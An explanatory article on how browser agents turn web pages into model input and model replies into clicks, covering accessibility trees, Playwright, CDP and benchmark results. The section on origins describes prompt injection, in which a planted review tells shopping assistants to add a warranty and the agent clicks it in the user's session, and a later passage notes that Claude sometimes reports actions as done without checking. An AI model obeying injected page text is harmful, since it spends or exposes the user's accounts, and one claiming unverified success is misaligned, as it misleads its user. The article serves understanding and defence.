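# How language models control web browsers, and the risks on live websites

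## What a browser agent is and how it works

A browser agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read web pages and act on them. A user gives it a task in ordinary words, such as finding a flight or returning a parcel, and the agent works on it by clicking links, filling in fields and reading the pages that load. The model produces only text, so a second program, the harness, prepares each page as input for the model and carries out the model's replies as clicks and keystrokes in the browser. Two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently if one harness supplies a picture of the page and the other supplies a list of its buttons.

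### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to put the cheapest kettle from a small online shop into the basket. The shop here is invented, but the format is that of Playwright MCP, a program that connects a language model to a browser. The harness opens the shop's front page and gives the model the user's request along with a text snapshot of the page:

```
- heading "Corner Kitchen" [level=1] [ref=e3]
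- searchbox "Search products" [ref=e5]
- link "Basket (0)" [ref=e7]
```

Each line gives the kind of element, its name and an element id, which is a short label that the harness attaches so that the model can refer to the element. The model replies with a command:

```
browser_type { target: "e5", text: "kettle", submit: true }
```

The harness looks up which element e5 stands for, types the word into it and submits the search. The shop's server returns a page of results, and the harness takes a new snapshot:

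```
- link "Glass kettle, 1.5 litres" [ref=e11]
- text: £38.00
- button "Add to basket" [ref=e12]
- link "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres" [ref=e15]
- text: £24.00
- button "Add to basket" [ref=e16]
```

The two buttons have the same name, so the model has to identify the right one by its id. It replies with a click on e16. In the next snapshot, the link at the top reads "Basket (1)", which is the only evidence the model has that the click worked. The model then ends the task with a message to the user.

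*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the same loop in general terms. At step *t*, the page is in state *s<sub>t</sub>*. The agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* = *O*(*s<sub>t</sub>*), which is whatever the harness extracts from that state. The model uses the observation and the user's goal *g* to select an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, which changes the page, and the next step begins. The loop ends when the task is complete, the agent can make no progress, or the agent decides to stop.

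The notation shows where errors can enter. The model receives *o<sub>t</sub>* but not *s<sub>t</sub>*, so its reasoning omits anything the harness leaves out. Delay can also cause errors, because the model may take several seconds to reply. By the time the harness applies the reply to the page, a price may have changed or a banner may have covered the button. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers give an outside program no standard way to freeze a page while the model is working.

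### What the browser holds and how a program reaches it

A page usually arrives from the server as HTML, a text file in which tags mark headings, links, fields and other elements. The browser turns that file into a tree in memory, the Document Object Model (DOM), and draws the page from the tree. MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, a reference page for web developers, gives a small example in which the root has two branches, a head that contains the title and a body that contains a heading and a paragraph. Scripts can add, change and delete parts of the tree at any time, so on a busy shopping site the DOM may soon differ a good deal from the HTML the server sent. A harness that needs the current state of the page therefore reads the DOM.

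The browser uses the DOM to build a second, simpler tree, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. Each entry has a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state, such as checked or unchecked, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*. web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree* compares it to a web page from the 1990s, with a few images, many links and perhaps a field and a button. The kettle snapshots above come from this tree. It suits a language model because it is short and already in words, but it has gaps. For example, a hidden form field is absent from the tree even though the browser submits it with the rest of the form (Iqbal, 2026, *What It Is, Not What It Says*).

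A harness can also send the model a screenshot. An ordinary screenshot covers only the viewport, which is the part of the page currently visible in the browser window, excluding the tabs and address bar. An agent that works from screenshots therefore has to scroll to see anything further down the page. To click something, it gives the coordinates of a point, whereas a text-based agent would give an element id.

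The harness usually controls Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which Chrome's engineers maintain for inspecting and debugging pages. A program sends the browser short structured messages, each with a command from a group such as DOM, Network or Page. One command captures a screenshot, and another presses or releases the mouse button at given coordinates. Browser extensions can also send these commands, so an agent can control a browser from inside it.

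Playwright is a software library that works one level higher. Microsoft's *Playwright* project page describes it as a framework for web testing and automation, and it controls Chromium, Firefox and WebKit through a single set of commands. A programmer writes a command to click a certain button, and the library handles the messages to the browser. Its documentation is still mostly about testing, but people who build agents need much the same things as people who test websites, and many agent builders have adopted it.

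### Logged-in sessions and the three kinds of web access

When a user signs in to an online shop, the shop's server sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with each later request to that shop. The server treats requests that carry the cookie as coming from that user. This logged-in session lasts until the cookie expires or the user signs out.

An agent that acts in such a browser has the user's powers on every site where the user is signed in. It can open past orders, change the delivery address or pay with a saved card without a password, because the browser attaches the cookie to the agent's requests just as it does to the user's. Some sites limit this somewhat by asking for the password again or for a one-time code before a sensitive step. Browsers also hold back pop-ups until the user has interacted with the page, ask before a site may use the camera,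 and show the site's address at the top of the window. As Iqbal notes, these browser safeguards all rely on a person performing each action and looking at each page.

How much an agent can do depends heavily on which browser it uses, if it uses one at all. When people say an AI is "browsing the web," they may mean any of three different arrangements.

A fetching tool can do the least. It requests a page, extracts the text and passes it to the model. It cannot press buttons and normally does not have the user's cookies. A model with such a tool can report the kettle's price if the price is in the text it received, but it cannot add the kettle to a basket.

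An agent in a separate browser can click and type, but it starts logged out of every site. Playwright creates such browsers as "contexts", which its *Isolation* page likens to incognito profiles, each with its own cookies and storage. This agent could still put the kettle in a basket as a guest. By default, Playwright MCP keeps cookies and logins from one session to the next, and the user has to switch on an option to start each session fresh. It can also load a saved login from a file. Once the user has signed in to the shop in that browser, the agent can act as the user there, but still not at the user's bank.

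An agent that runs in the user's own browser can use every account the user is logged in to there. Playwright MCP offers this through an extension that connects to tabs that are already open, and several commercial products work in a similar way. Such an agent could buy a kettle through the user's shopping account, but it could also read the user's email in another tab.

### Origins and prompt injection

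Browsers have long had to keep one site's code away from another site's data. They separate sites by origin, which is the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Two pages of the same shop normally share an origin, but the http and https versions of the shop have different origins, and its payment provider has another. Under the same-origin policy, a script that belongs to one origin cannot read or change the content of another, so a script on the kettle shop's page cannot read the bank account page open in the next tab.

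The policy deliberately lets a page embed images and scripts from other origins, as web.dev's *Same-origin policy* explains. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of web pages, with a median of 66 on the thousand most popular sites. When the shop loads an advertising company's script into its own page, the browser treats whatever that script writes there as the shop's own content. It treats customer reviews on the page the same way, although the shop didn't write them.

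This is mostly tolerable for a human visitor, who only reads the review. With an agent, it allows prompt injection, which is text in a page or other outside content that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a review of the steel kettle might end with a sentence telling shopping assistants to add a five-year warranty to the order. That sentence can't click anything or send data in the browser, so the same-origin policy has nothing to block. But the harness copies it into the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model may follow it by replying with a click on the warranty button. The harness then performs the click inside the user's session.

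Iqbal calls an agent in this position a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. The most similar ordinary web attack is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts executable code into a page. Websites defend against it by removing code from whatever visitors submit, but a plain English sentence contains no code, so it gets through unchanged.

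The harm such a sentence can do differs among the three arrangements. A model that can only fetch pages may be misled into giving a false answer, but an agent in the user's own browser can be misled into acting on any site where the user is signed in.

### From World of Bits to commercial products

Researchers began training programs to operate web pages before language models were very useful for this. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues built a platform on which agents completed web tasks with low-level mouse and keyboard actions. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks as questions and recorded themselves answering them on real websites. Because live sites change, the researchers stored the web traffic and replayed it offline so every agent saw the same pages. The agents learned partly by imitating the recordings (behavioural cloning) and partly by trial and error with a reward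 for success (reinforcement learning).

The MiniWoB benchmark came out of the same work. It consists of small artificial pages, 160 by 210 pixels, each with a written goal such as ticking certain boxes. In most tasks the agent receives a single reward at the end, +1 for success or −1 for failure. This makes learning slow, because an agent that clicks at random almost never fills in a whole form correctly and so has almost no successes to learn from.

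*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem by limiting the actions the agent tried. The system turned a recording of someone forwarding an email into a rough outline: click an email title, click "Forward", type an address, click "Send". The agent then tried only actions that fitted the outline, and had to learn for itself which email to click and which address to type. It needed 3 to 10 demonstrations per task, compared with about 200 for the 2017 system.

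Liu and colleagues also released a harder set of tasks, MiniWoB++. In one of them, the agent had to tick between 5 and 12 boxes. An agent trained by imitation and then by trial and error never succeeded. It tended to press "Submit" too early, or to tick and untick the same box repeatedly. The outline method succeeded 84% of the time. In another task, the agent had to act on every matching post in a social media feed, which could take 12 steps. The imitating agent succeeded 1% of the time, and the outline method never did.

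These agents acted on DOM elements directly, much as the kettle agent does with its ids. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) used mouse and keyboard actions instead, arguing that many MiniWoB++ tasks need clicks or drags that element commands cannot express, and that the skill should transfer better to programs without a compact DOM. Agents still differ in whether they act on page elements or use the mouse and keyboard. *WebShop* (2022) criticized MiniWoB for never requiring long chains of decisions across several pages, which shopping for a kettle involves.

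All of these systems had to learn how a form works from demonstrations and rewards, whereas a large language model has already learned a good deal about forms and "Submit" buttons from its training text. In 2021 OpenAI used its GPT-3 model to build WebGPT, which answered questions by searching and reading the web. The following year the programmer Nat Friedman published natbot. According to Willison (2022), in *nat/natbot*, it opened a browser with Playwright and passed GPT-3 a version of the DOM. This is the same basic loop as in the kettle example.

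Developers later returned to reinforcement learning, this time using it to train such models. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reported that the team's codename for the computer-use part was "World of Bits 2". Casey Chu, one of its developers, guessed that training used something like 100,000 times as much computing power as the 2017 work. Chu's colleague Issa Fulford said that the model has to manage a basic version of a task before reinforcement learning can improve its performance. The MiniWoB agents often got stuck at that first step. By 2026 the products included Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Anyone could also assemble an agent from open-source frameworks such as Browser Use.

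## How a web page is turned into input for the model

Few harnesses send the model a page's entire HTML, because the text is usually far too long. Language models read text in tokens, which are pieces of a few characters each. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single page runs to between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks such as ordering equipment and filtering lists. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) cites pages of up to 800,000 tokens from work on another agent, which typically called its model about 25 times per task. Sending pages of that size at every step would be slow and expensive, since every token adds to the delay and the cost. Many would not fit into the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once.

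Most of the HTML is also irrelevant to the task, including scripts, styling, tracking code and layers of containers that only position things on the screen. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) analysed recordings of people carrying out tasks on 137 real websites and found an average of 2,473 nodes in a page's DOM. During a task, people acted on a page a median of six times, on one element each time. An agent has to read more than it clicks, such as the prices of kettles it doesn't choose, but much of the page is still unnecessary.

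### One search form in four formats

Suppose the kettle shop's search form looks like this in HTML:

```
<form class="sf sf--wide" action="/search">
  <script>track("search_form_view");</script>
  <label for="q">Search products</label>
  <input id="q" name="q" type="search" class="sf__in">
  <input type="hidden" name="visit" value="9f31c7">
  <select name="dept" aria-label="Department">
    <option>All departments</option>
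    <option>Kitchen</option>
  </select>
  <button type="submit"><svg aria-hidden="true"><path d="M10 2a8 8 0 1 0 5 14"/></svg></button>
  <p style="display:none">No products found</p>
</form>
```

On the screen, a visitor sees the words "Search products", a text box, a drop-down list of departments and a button with a magnifying glass on it. A harness that prunes the DOM might turn the form into this:

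```
Search products
[1] <input type="search" name="q">
[2] <select aria-label="Department"> All departments, Kitchen
[3] <button type="submit">
```

The harness numbered the three elements the agent can use and kept just enough of each to tell them apart. It dropped the script because only the browser needs it, the class names because they mostly control styling, the path because it is a list of coordinates for drawing the magnifying glass, and the hidden field because the agent has nothing to enter there. It also dropped the last paragraph, because the shop reveals it only when a search fails and a model that received it now might conclude that the shop sells no kettles.

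Many harnesses prune by fixed rules of this kind. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, includes a version of natbot that skips a fixed list of tags, including those for scripts, styles, drawings and embedded frames. Such rules can easily remove too much. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), a second paper by Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, measured how small a deletion can break a task. The researchers took steps from successful runs, deleted the parts of the page that the model had named as relevant, and narrowed the deletion down to the smallest one that still made the agent fail. In 80% of the 59 WorkArena cases, that smallest deletion was a single item, such as one element's text or one attribute.

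The items that mattered varied by site. On WebLinx, a collection of recorded steps from real websites, removing all text would have removed something essential in 59.5% of cases. On WorkArena it would have done so in 30.5% of cases, but there the class names that the kettle harness discarded were essential in 10.2% of cases, and id attributes were essential in 16.9%. A pruning rule that works well on one site may therefore fail on another.

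The second text format is the accessibility tree, for which the browser does the pruning. In the style of Playwright MCP, and slightly simplified, the form becomes:

```
- text: Search products
- searchbox "Search products" [ref=e4]
- combobox "Department" [ref=e5]:
  - option "All departments" [selected]
  - option "Kitchen"
- button [ref=e6]
```

The browser has matched the label to the text box and used it as the box's name, whereas the pruned DOM left the model to infer that connection. The button has no name, because it contains no text and the HTML marks its icon as decoration. The pruned DOM kept the attribute showing that the button submits the form, but here the model has to guess this from the button's position after a search box.

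A screenshot shows the model what a button looks like, such as a magnifying glass icon, but the model has to specify the button's coordinates to click it. Schiepanski and Piël (2025) note in *Beyond Pixels* that model providers shrink images before the model processes them, and that small controls can be lost as a result.

The fourth format combines the picture with the ids. The harness draws a numbered box around each usable element in the screenshot, which researchers call set-of-marks prompting. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes BrowserGym, a widely used research harness that labels every element with an id, the position and size of its box, and a number between 0 and 1 for how much of it is visible. The positions match the screenshot's pixels, so the boxes are easy to draw. In the kettle shop, the model would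 see a magnifying glass inside box 3 and could reply with the number 3 instead of estimating a point to click.

Harnesses often send the marked picture with a text version of the page that uses the same numbers. *Plan-MCTS* (2026), for example, pairs the picture with the accessibility tree. The two do not always match. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) instructs the model that an id in the tree may be missing from the screenshot.

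### Where the model's page differs from the visitor's

On a checkout page, the card number fields often sit in an iframe, which shows a second document inside the page. If the payment company serves that document, the same-origin policy stops a script in the shop's page from reading it. A harness that collects the DOM with such a script gets an empty frame where the user sees a form. Schiepanski and Piël point out that a screenshot does include the form.

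Harnesses that use the browser's own control interfaces can reach more of the frames within a page. Playwright MCP, for example, gives an element inside the first frame an id such as f1e12, according to the *Snapshots* page of its documentation. One published version of Browser Use's code leaves out frames from other origins unless the developer switches them on. It also sets a default limit of 100 frames and five levels of nesting, because a page full of advertisements can contain many frames.

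Shadow DOM causes a similar gap. It is a separate subtree that a component, such as a date picker, attaches to an element of the page. A harness that copies the page's HTML in the ordinary way gets the date picker's outer tag but none of the dates. The browser includes the subtree when it draws the page and builds the accessibility tree. *WorkArena* (2024) describes BrowserGym as able to handle both frames and shadow DOM.

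A canvas, an area of the page that a script paints pixel by pixel, is harder to represent in any text format. Some maps, charts and drawing programs use one. The DOM contains one element for the whole area, and words painted on it exist only as pixels. The harness has to send a picture for the model to read them, and Playwright recommends adding a screenshot for canvas applications, charts and pages that consist mostly of images.

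Screenshots leave out anything below the viewport. The DOM and the accessibility tree normally cover the whole page, but many sites load more results only when the visitor scrolls, and until then no format contains them. To save tokens, some harnesses also cut the text down to the viewport, but the model may then report that a product is missing when it is further down the page.

Missing names are common, and not only on icon buttons. Kwon and Lee show part of a shopping page's tree in which a product appears as a heading, an unnamed link, an unnamed image and a price. The model can probably tell that the link leads to the product because it is next to the heading. In a row of unnamed icons for "save", "share" and "delete", the order gives little help, and a model that guesses wrong may share or delete something by mistake. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) adds that on some pages the tree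 hides important controls or lists them in an order that is hard for a model to follow.

The text formats also contain little information about how a page looks. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list overlapping elements, background colours, fonts and the contents of images among the details that only a screenshot shows. If the kettle shop uses a styling rule to strike out an old price, the tree may contain both prices, £38.00 and £24.00, without showing which one applies.

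Clicks fail when another element covers the target. In one example, an agent tries to press Google's search button while the menu of suggestions covers it. Playwright returns an error instead of clicking, and BrowserGym passes the error message to the model with the next observation so that the model can try something else. To prevent such failures, Browser Use's code filters out covered elements, which it identifies from the order in which the browser paints elements.

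Finally, a page can contain text that no visitor sees. The browser keeps the kettle form's "No products found" out of the accessibility tree because the style rule removes it from display. White text on a white background, or text positioned beyond the edge of the screen, normally stays in the tree. Web developers use off-screen text to tell blind users, for example, that a link opens a new window, but attackers can use it too. A screenshot doesn't show such text, but most harnesses that send screenshots also send text.

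### How the formats compare in tests

Schiepanski and Piël compared the formats on the same pages. A person solved 18 tasks on live websites, producing 52 page states, and two engineers marked the elements that would move each task forward. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, each page state in each format and counted how often it picked the right elements.

| What the model received | Average tokens | Correct |
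|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 139,780 | 42% |
| HTML shortened by D2Snap | 21,130 | 73% |
| Screenshot with numbered marks, plus text | 3,780 | 67% |
| The text from the marked version, without the picture | 1,460 | 62% |
| Plain screenshot | 2,290 | 2% |

D2Snap, Schiepanski and Piël's own pruning method, merges nested containers, discards less useful attributes and shortens long passages, but leaves buttons, links and other controls as they are. Raw HTML did badly partly because 42% of the pages exceeded GPT-4o's context window of 128,000 tokens. When they removed nearly all the HTML structure and kept only text with the controls in it, success fell to 46%, so some of the markup was useful to the model.

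Because the test used only 52 pages, the differences between 62%, 67% and 73% may be due to chance. The 2% for plain screenshots is far below that range, but it reflects GPT-4o's difficulty in giving exact coordinates, which later models may have less of. The test also covered only choosing elements, so the model never had to recover from a mistake or detect that a page had changed.

In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto and colleagues tested newer models on 330 whole WorkArena tasks, with at most 15 steps per task, and changed only the format of the page. For some of these models, the table gives the percentage of tasks completed. "Effort" is a setting for how long the model reasons before it replies.

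| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree plus screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7 | 32.1 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4 | 27.6 | not tested |
| *Tokens per step (GPT-5.1, high effort)* | *6,720* | *56,653* | *7,446* |

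The stronger models did considerably better with HTML, which took more than eight times as many tokens, while most of the weaker models did worse. The result held when the researchers wrote both formats in the same notation. HTML helped most with filtering and sorting lists and with reading charts. It tended to hurt performance on filling in forms and ordering from a catalogue, where the weaker models lost the most.

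The error logs contain a possible explanation. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b much more often gave the id of an element that did not exist, perhaps because the text was so long. GPT-5.1 did not, and it made fewer clicks that landed on an overlapping element. The HTML in this experiment included layout information, such as which element lies on top of which. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used this information, but they did not test this by removing it. If they are right, adding a few layout details to the tree might provide part of the advantage without the full HTML. All the tasks ran on one company's software, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

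Adding a screenshot to the tree made much less difference, between 1.2 and 6.7 percentage points for the proprietary models that accept images. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found no significant effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site. The model completed 12.5% of ordinary tasks with the tree alone and 8.6% with a screenshot added, with about 105 runs per setup. Neither test focused on pages that present most of their information visually, such as maps or canvases, where the results would surely be different.

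Agents that receive only screenshots still do worse than agents that receive the page as text. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. On the unmodified sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 72% of tasks with a text version of the DOM and 28% with screenshots. GPT-5.4 passed 61% with text and 10% with screenshots, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 55% and 34%. The text agents used the Browser Use library and the screenshot agents used BrowserGym, so the gap reflects the difference in harness as well as format. The results also vary widely between models, which suggests that much depends on how well each model has learned to work from images.

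### Shortening the text further

An accessibility tree of several thousand tokens is still mostly things the agent will not use, and researchers have tried several ways to trim it. Simple pruning rules reliably save tokens but do not reliably improve the agent's success rate. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) applied the same rules to three existing agents, each with two models. Token use fell in all six combinations, while the success rate rose in three and fell slightly in the other three.

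A language model can also choose the relevant parts. FocusAgent does this for each page and, according to *Efficient GUI Agents*, often removes more than 80% of the tree. But when Enomoto's group adapted FocusAgent to HTML, it took an average of 106 seconds per WorkArena page, longer than the 66 seconds a whole step took with the full HTML.

Prune4Web, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reduces this delay by having the model write a short program that scores and filters the elements, but this still took 28 seconds per page in the same comparison. Searching for elements that resemble the task's wording is faster, at about three seconds or less, but it misses controls that share no words with the task, such as a "Continue" button when the task is to buy a kettle.

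The best compromise Enomoto and colleagues found was a fixed pruning program, optimized in advance for each benchmark. It ran in about a tenth of a second and cut the time per WorkArena step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds, while keeping 84% of the original success rate. That may be acceptable for someone waiting at the screen, but losing about one success in six is a major drawback when failure has serious consequences.

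Kwon and Lee try to shorten the page without completely deleting parts of it. A small trained model divides the accessibility tree into regions, such as a navigation bar or a set of search filters, and another briefly describes what each region is for. The agent's own model then selects the regions it needs in full and receives one line about each of the others. If it selects the wrong regions, it can request all of them in full.

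While the agent stays on the page, the harness updates only what has changed. This saves a good deal of work, because 52.9% of actions within a page in the analysed recordings added or removed no elements. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, the method shortened GPT-5.1's input by 30% and raised its overall success rate from 45.2% to 47.5%. Results improved on shopping, code-hosting and map tasks but worsened on the discussion forum and the content management system.

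### Why research settled on the accessibility tree

Researchers adopted the accessibility tree when models could take in much less text than they can now. *WebArena* (2023) offered each page as raw HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, and described the tree as more compact than the DOM while keeping most of the page's structure. It could also limit any of the three to the viewport so that the page would fit in the model's input. Later work on the same benchmark, including *Improving LLM-based Autonomous Web Agents with Filtering* (2026), tried to reduce the tree further.

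The accessibility tree was also convenient. The browser builds it anyway, and BrowserGym obtains it through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, so a research group can use it without writing its own pruning rules. *It's a TRAP!* gives two reasons for using it that matter especially in experiments: the format is reproducible, and it works with models that cannot process images. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how pages respond to actions, using more than a million recorded interactions with websites. They chose the tree for these recordings partly because other graphical programs have accessibility trees too. They also converted some of the data into HTML and other formats so that their model would not depend on just one.

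Text snapshots can take more tokens than screenshots, although Playwright cites lower token use as another reason to use them. In Enomoto's WorkArena experiment, the tree took 6,720 tokens per step, and adding a screenshot took only 726 more. A tree grows with every link on the page, but a screenshot's token count depends only on the image's dimensions. The stronger reason to use the tree is that each id refers to one exact element, so the model does not have to estimate where to click.

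## How the model's output becomes clicks and keystrokes

The harness has to identify the action in the model's reply, find the right place on the page and send the browser a mouse or keyboard event there. natbot, which Nat Friedman wrote for GPT-3 in September 2022, does all of this in a short script.

### natbot

natbot's prompt offers the model five commands:

```
SCROLL UP
SCROLL DOWN
CLICK X
TYPE X "TEXT"
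TYPESUBMIT X "TEXT"
```

X is an element id. TYPESUBMIT types the text and then presses Enter. No command ends the task, so the model cannot signal that it has finished.

The prompt also explains the simplified page format and gives three worked examples. In one, the objective is to find a two-bedroom house in Anchorage for under $750,000, the browser is on Google's front page, and the right command is `TYPESUBMIT 8 "anchorage redfin"`. After the examples, the script inserts the current page, the user's objective, the page's address and the previous command. The prompt ends with "YOUR COMMAND:". GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and a command was most likely to come next. The model had no record of anything before the previous command, so it had to infer its progress from the page.

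Friedman, posting as natfriedman (2022), called natbot a toy and "quite flakey". According to the same thread, the hardest part was turning the DOM into something GPT-3 could read in a single prompt.

Before each prompt, the version of the script included in LangChain requests a snapshot of the DOM through CDP, including the rectangle that each element occupies. It converts the rectangles from physical pixels to the units browsers use to lay out pages, because a high-resolution screen may use two physical pixels for each unit. If a Mac reports a ratio of one, the script treats that as wrong and uses two. It then calculates the centre of each rectangle and stores it under the element's id in the prompt. If the model replies `CLICK 24`, the script looks up 24 and has Playwright click the mouse at the stored point.

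Clicking at an element's stored position works only if the page hasn't been scrolled. The position is measured from the top of the page, and the script's test for visible elements uses the same measure, but Playwright's mouse command measures from the top of the viewport. natbot's viewport is 1,080 pixels tall, and `SCROLL DOWN` moves the page by that amount. A button 1,500 pixels down the page is then 420 pixels below the top of the viewport, but the script doesn't subtract the scroll distance, so it still clicks at 1,500, which is outside the viewport.

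The list of stored positions can also go out of date. The script numbers the elements from 0 each time it reads a page, but it does not clear the list when a click leads to a new page. If the old page had 40 elements and the new one has 20, a mistaken `CLICK 24` clicks where element 24 used to be. If the list has no entry for the id, the script prints a message for the programmer. The prompt has no place for errors, so the model next receives `CLICK 24` as its previous command, as if the click had worked.

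On the project page for *natbot*, Nat Friedman invited others to improve the prompt and the conversion of the DOM, and to let the agent use several tabs.

### From free text to tool calls

A model that can write anything may also reply "I'll open the first result" or give two commands at once. A script that expects the word CLICK and a number cannot use either reply. Later harnesses kept the short list of commands but specified the format more strictly. WebArena's commands, for example, put the id in square brackets, as in `click [24]`. The text-based agents that Yin and colleagues tested write one call per step, in the form of a line of Python:

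```
click('a51')
fill('b22', 'hello')
select_option('c3', 'California')
press('48', 'Enter')
```

Researchers call such a list an action grammar. This one also covers hovering, dragging, scrolling and waiting. The model can stop either by sending the user a final message or by declaring the task impossible. Each id must be a quoted string from the current page, and the harness rejects a call that contains any other id. This prevents the model from making up its own description of where an element is in the DOM, a mistake that looser formats allow.

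Many harnesses now use tool calls. With each request, the developer sends the model a list of tools and their parameters. The model's choice comes back as structured data, so the harness does not have to search for a command in a paragraph of prose. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers who build browser agents on the company's Claude models, describes 27 tools that are available by default. Without its tracking labels, a click looks like this:

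```
{
  "name": "left_click",
  "input": { "target": { "type": "ref", "ref": "ref_16" } }
}
```

The tool definitions add about 6,600 tokens to a request, roughly as many as the accessibility tree took per step in Enomoto's WorkArena experiment.

Browser Use also relied on a fixed list of actions before version 1.0, which has the model write code instead. Browser Use's *Available Tools* lists 21 actions. Most are things a person does in a browser, such as `click`, `input`, `scroll` and `go_back`, and `done` ends the task. The list also includes `extract`, which uses a language model to pull information out of a page, and `evaluate`, which let the model run JavaScript on the page even before version 1.0.

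A correctly formatted call can still be invalid. Anthropic's interface gives the model the permitted range for each input but does not enforce it, so the harness has to check. The model may also call a tool that the developer has switched off. In both cases the harness should return an error, and Anthropic advises making it specific. A message that a page timed out after 30 seconds and may be unavailable is more useful than "navigation failed" because it gives the model a reason to try another site.

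### One click, from reply to mouse event

In the kettle shop, the model calls `left_click` on ref_16, the steel kettle's "Add to basket" button. The harness reads the call, checks that it supports `left_click`, and looks up ref_16 in a table that links each reference to an element in the browser.

The element may no longer exist. If the shop has rebuilt its list of results since the model last read the page, the old button is gone, even if an identical one has replaced it. Anthropic's servers cannot detect this because the browser runs on the developer's side, so the harness has to detect it and return an error with an instruction to read the page again.

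The outcome is worse if the harness has reassigned the reference to another element. The shop might insert a sponsored copper kettle at the top of the results, and a harness that renumbers the page could then assign ref_16 to the copper kettle's button. The model would click the wrong button and receive no error. Anthropic therefore tells developers not to renumber references until the tab loads a new page.

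natbot renumbered at every step, but its prompt contained only the latest page. Many newer agents keep earlier snapshots in the conversation, so the model can pick an id from an old one. An early version of Browser Use reported the text of whatever it had clicked, which would expose many such mistakes. It would not expose this one, because both buttons are called "Add to basket".

If the harness uses Playwright, Playwright checks the button before clicking it. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, the button must be visible, enabled, and in the same place for two consecutive animation frames, and no other element may receive the click at the chosen point. Playwright also scrolls the button into view and tries again if the page removes it during the checks. If the button doesn't pass every check within the time limit, Playwright reports an error.

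Playwright's definition of "visible" is looser than a person's. A completely transparent element counts as visible if it has a size and the page's styling has not hidden it in certain other ways. A programmer can also force a click, which skips the check for whether another element covers the target. This is useful on pages where pointing at a button brings up a second element on top of it, but Playwright cannot distinguish that design from a bug that sends the click to the wrong element.

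Only after these checks does the browser receive a mouse event. Let the viewport be 1,536 pixels wide and 960 tall, with the centre of the button 450 pixels from the left and 300 from the top. A harness that uses CDP directly would send two messages:

```
Input.dispatchMouseEvent
  { type: "mousePressed",  x: 450, y: 300, button: "left", clickCount: 1 }
Input.dispatchMouseEvent
  { type: "mouseReleased", x: 450, y: 300, button: "left", clickCount: 1 }
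```

The shop's page responds as it would to a person's click and adds the kettle to the basket.

A harness that works without Playwright has to put the steps in the right order itself. WitNote's *cdp.go*, which controls Chrome, measures the element's centre, scrolls it into view and then presses the mouse button. If it clicks at the position measured before the scroll, it will miss any element that the scroll moved, much as natbot's clicks do.

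Chromium's click function for agents, in *click_tool.cc* (2025), accepts either a DOM node's number or a point in the viewport. It returns different errors for an unknown node, a disabled control, an off-screen element and a point outside the viewport, which is useful because each problem needs a different response. If the node is unknown, the model should read the page again, but a disabled button often means that a required field is still empty.

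After the click, the harness has to wait for the page to update before reading it again. If it reads too soon, the link at the top may still show "Basket (0)", and the model may add a second kettle. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide to controlling a whole desktop, gives sample code that waits half a second after a click. After each navigation, the early version of Browser Use waited for the browser to report that the page had loaded. Its model could also request a pause, three seconds by default. None of these methods guarantees that the basket has updated, because the shop's server may take longer than the harness waits.

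A click can also open a new tab. If the harness doesn't account for this, it will send the model another snapshot of the old page, and the model may respond as if the click had done nothing. natbot avoids the problem by editing the page's links before each click so that they open in the same tab. The early Browser Use code switched to the new tab and notified the model. Anthropic's interface adds a list of the open tabs to the result if the harness reports the change.

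Finally, the harness returns a short message such as "Clicked element ref_16", which confirms only that the harness sent the event. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing the model to take a screenshot after every step and say whether the step succeeded. The extra screenshots use time and tokens, but they can help the model catch a failed click before it takes the next step.

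### Typing into the right field

A mouse event has a position on the page, but a keystroke goes to whichever element has the focus, usually the last field the user clicked or reached with the Tab key. natbot's `TYPE` command clicks the field and then types. If a chat window has opened over the field, the click lands on the chat window, and the text may end up in a message to customer service.

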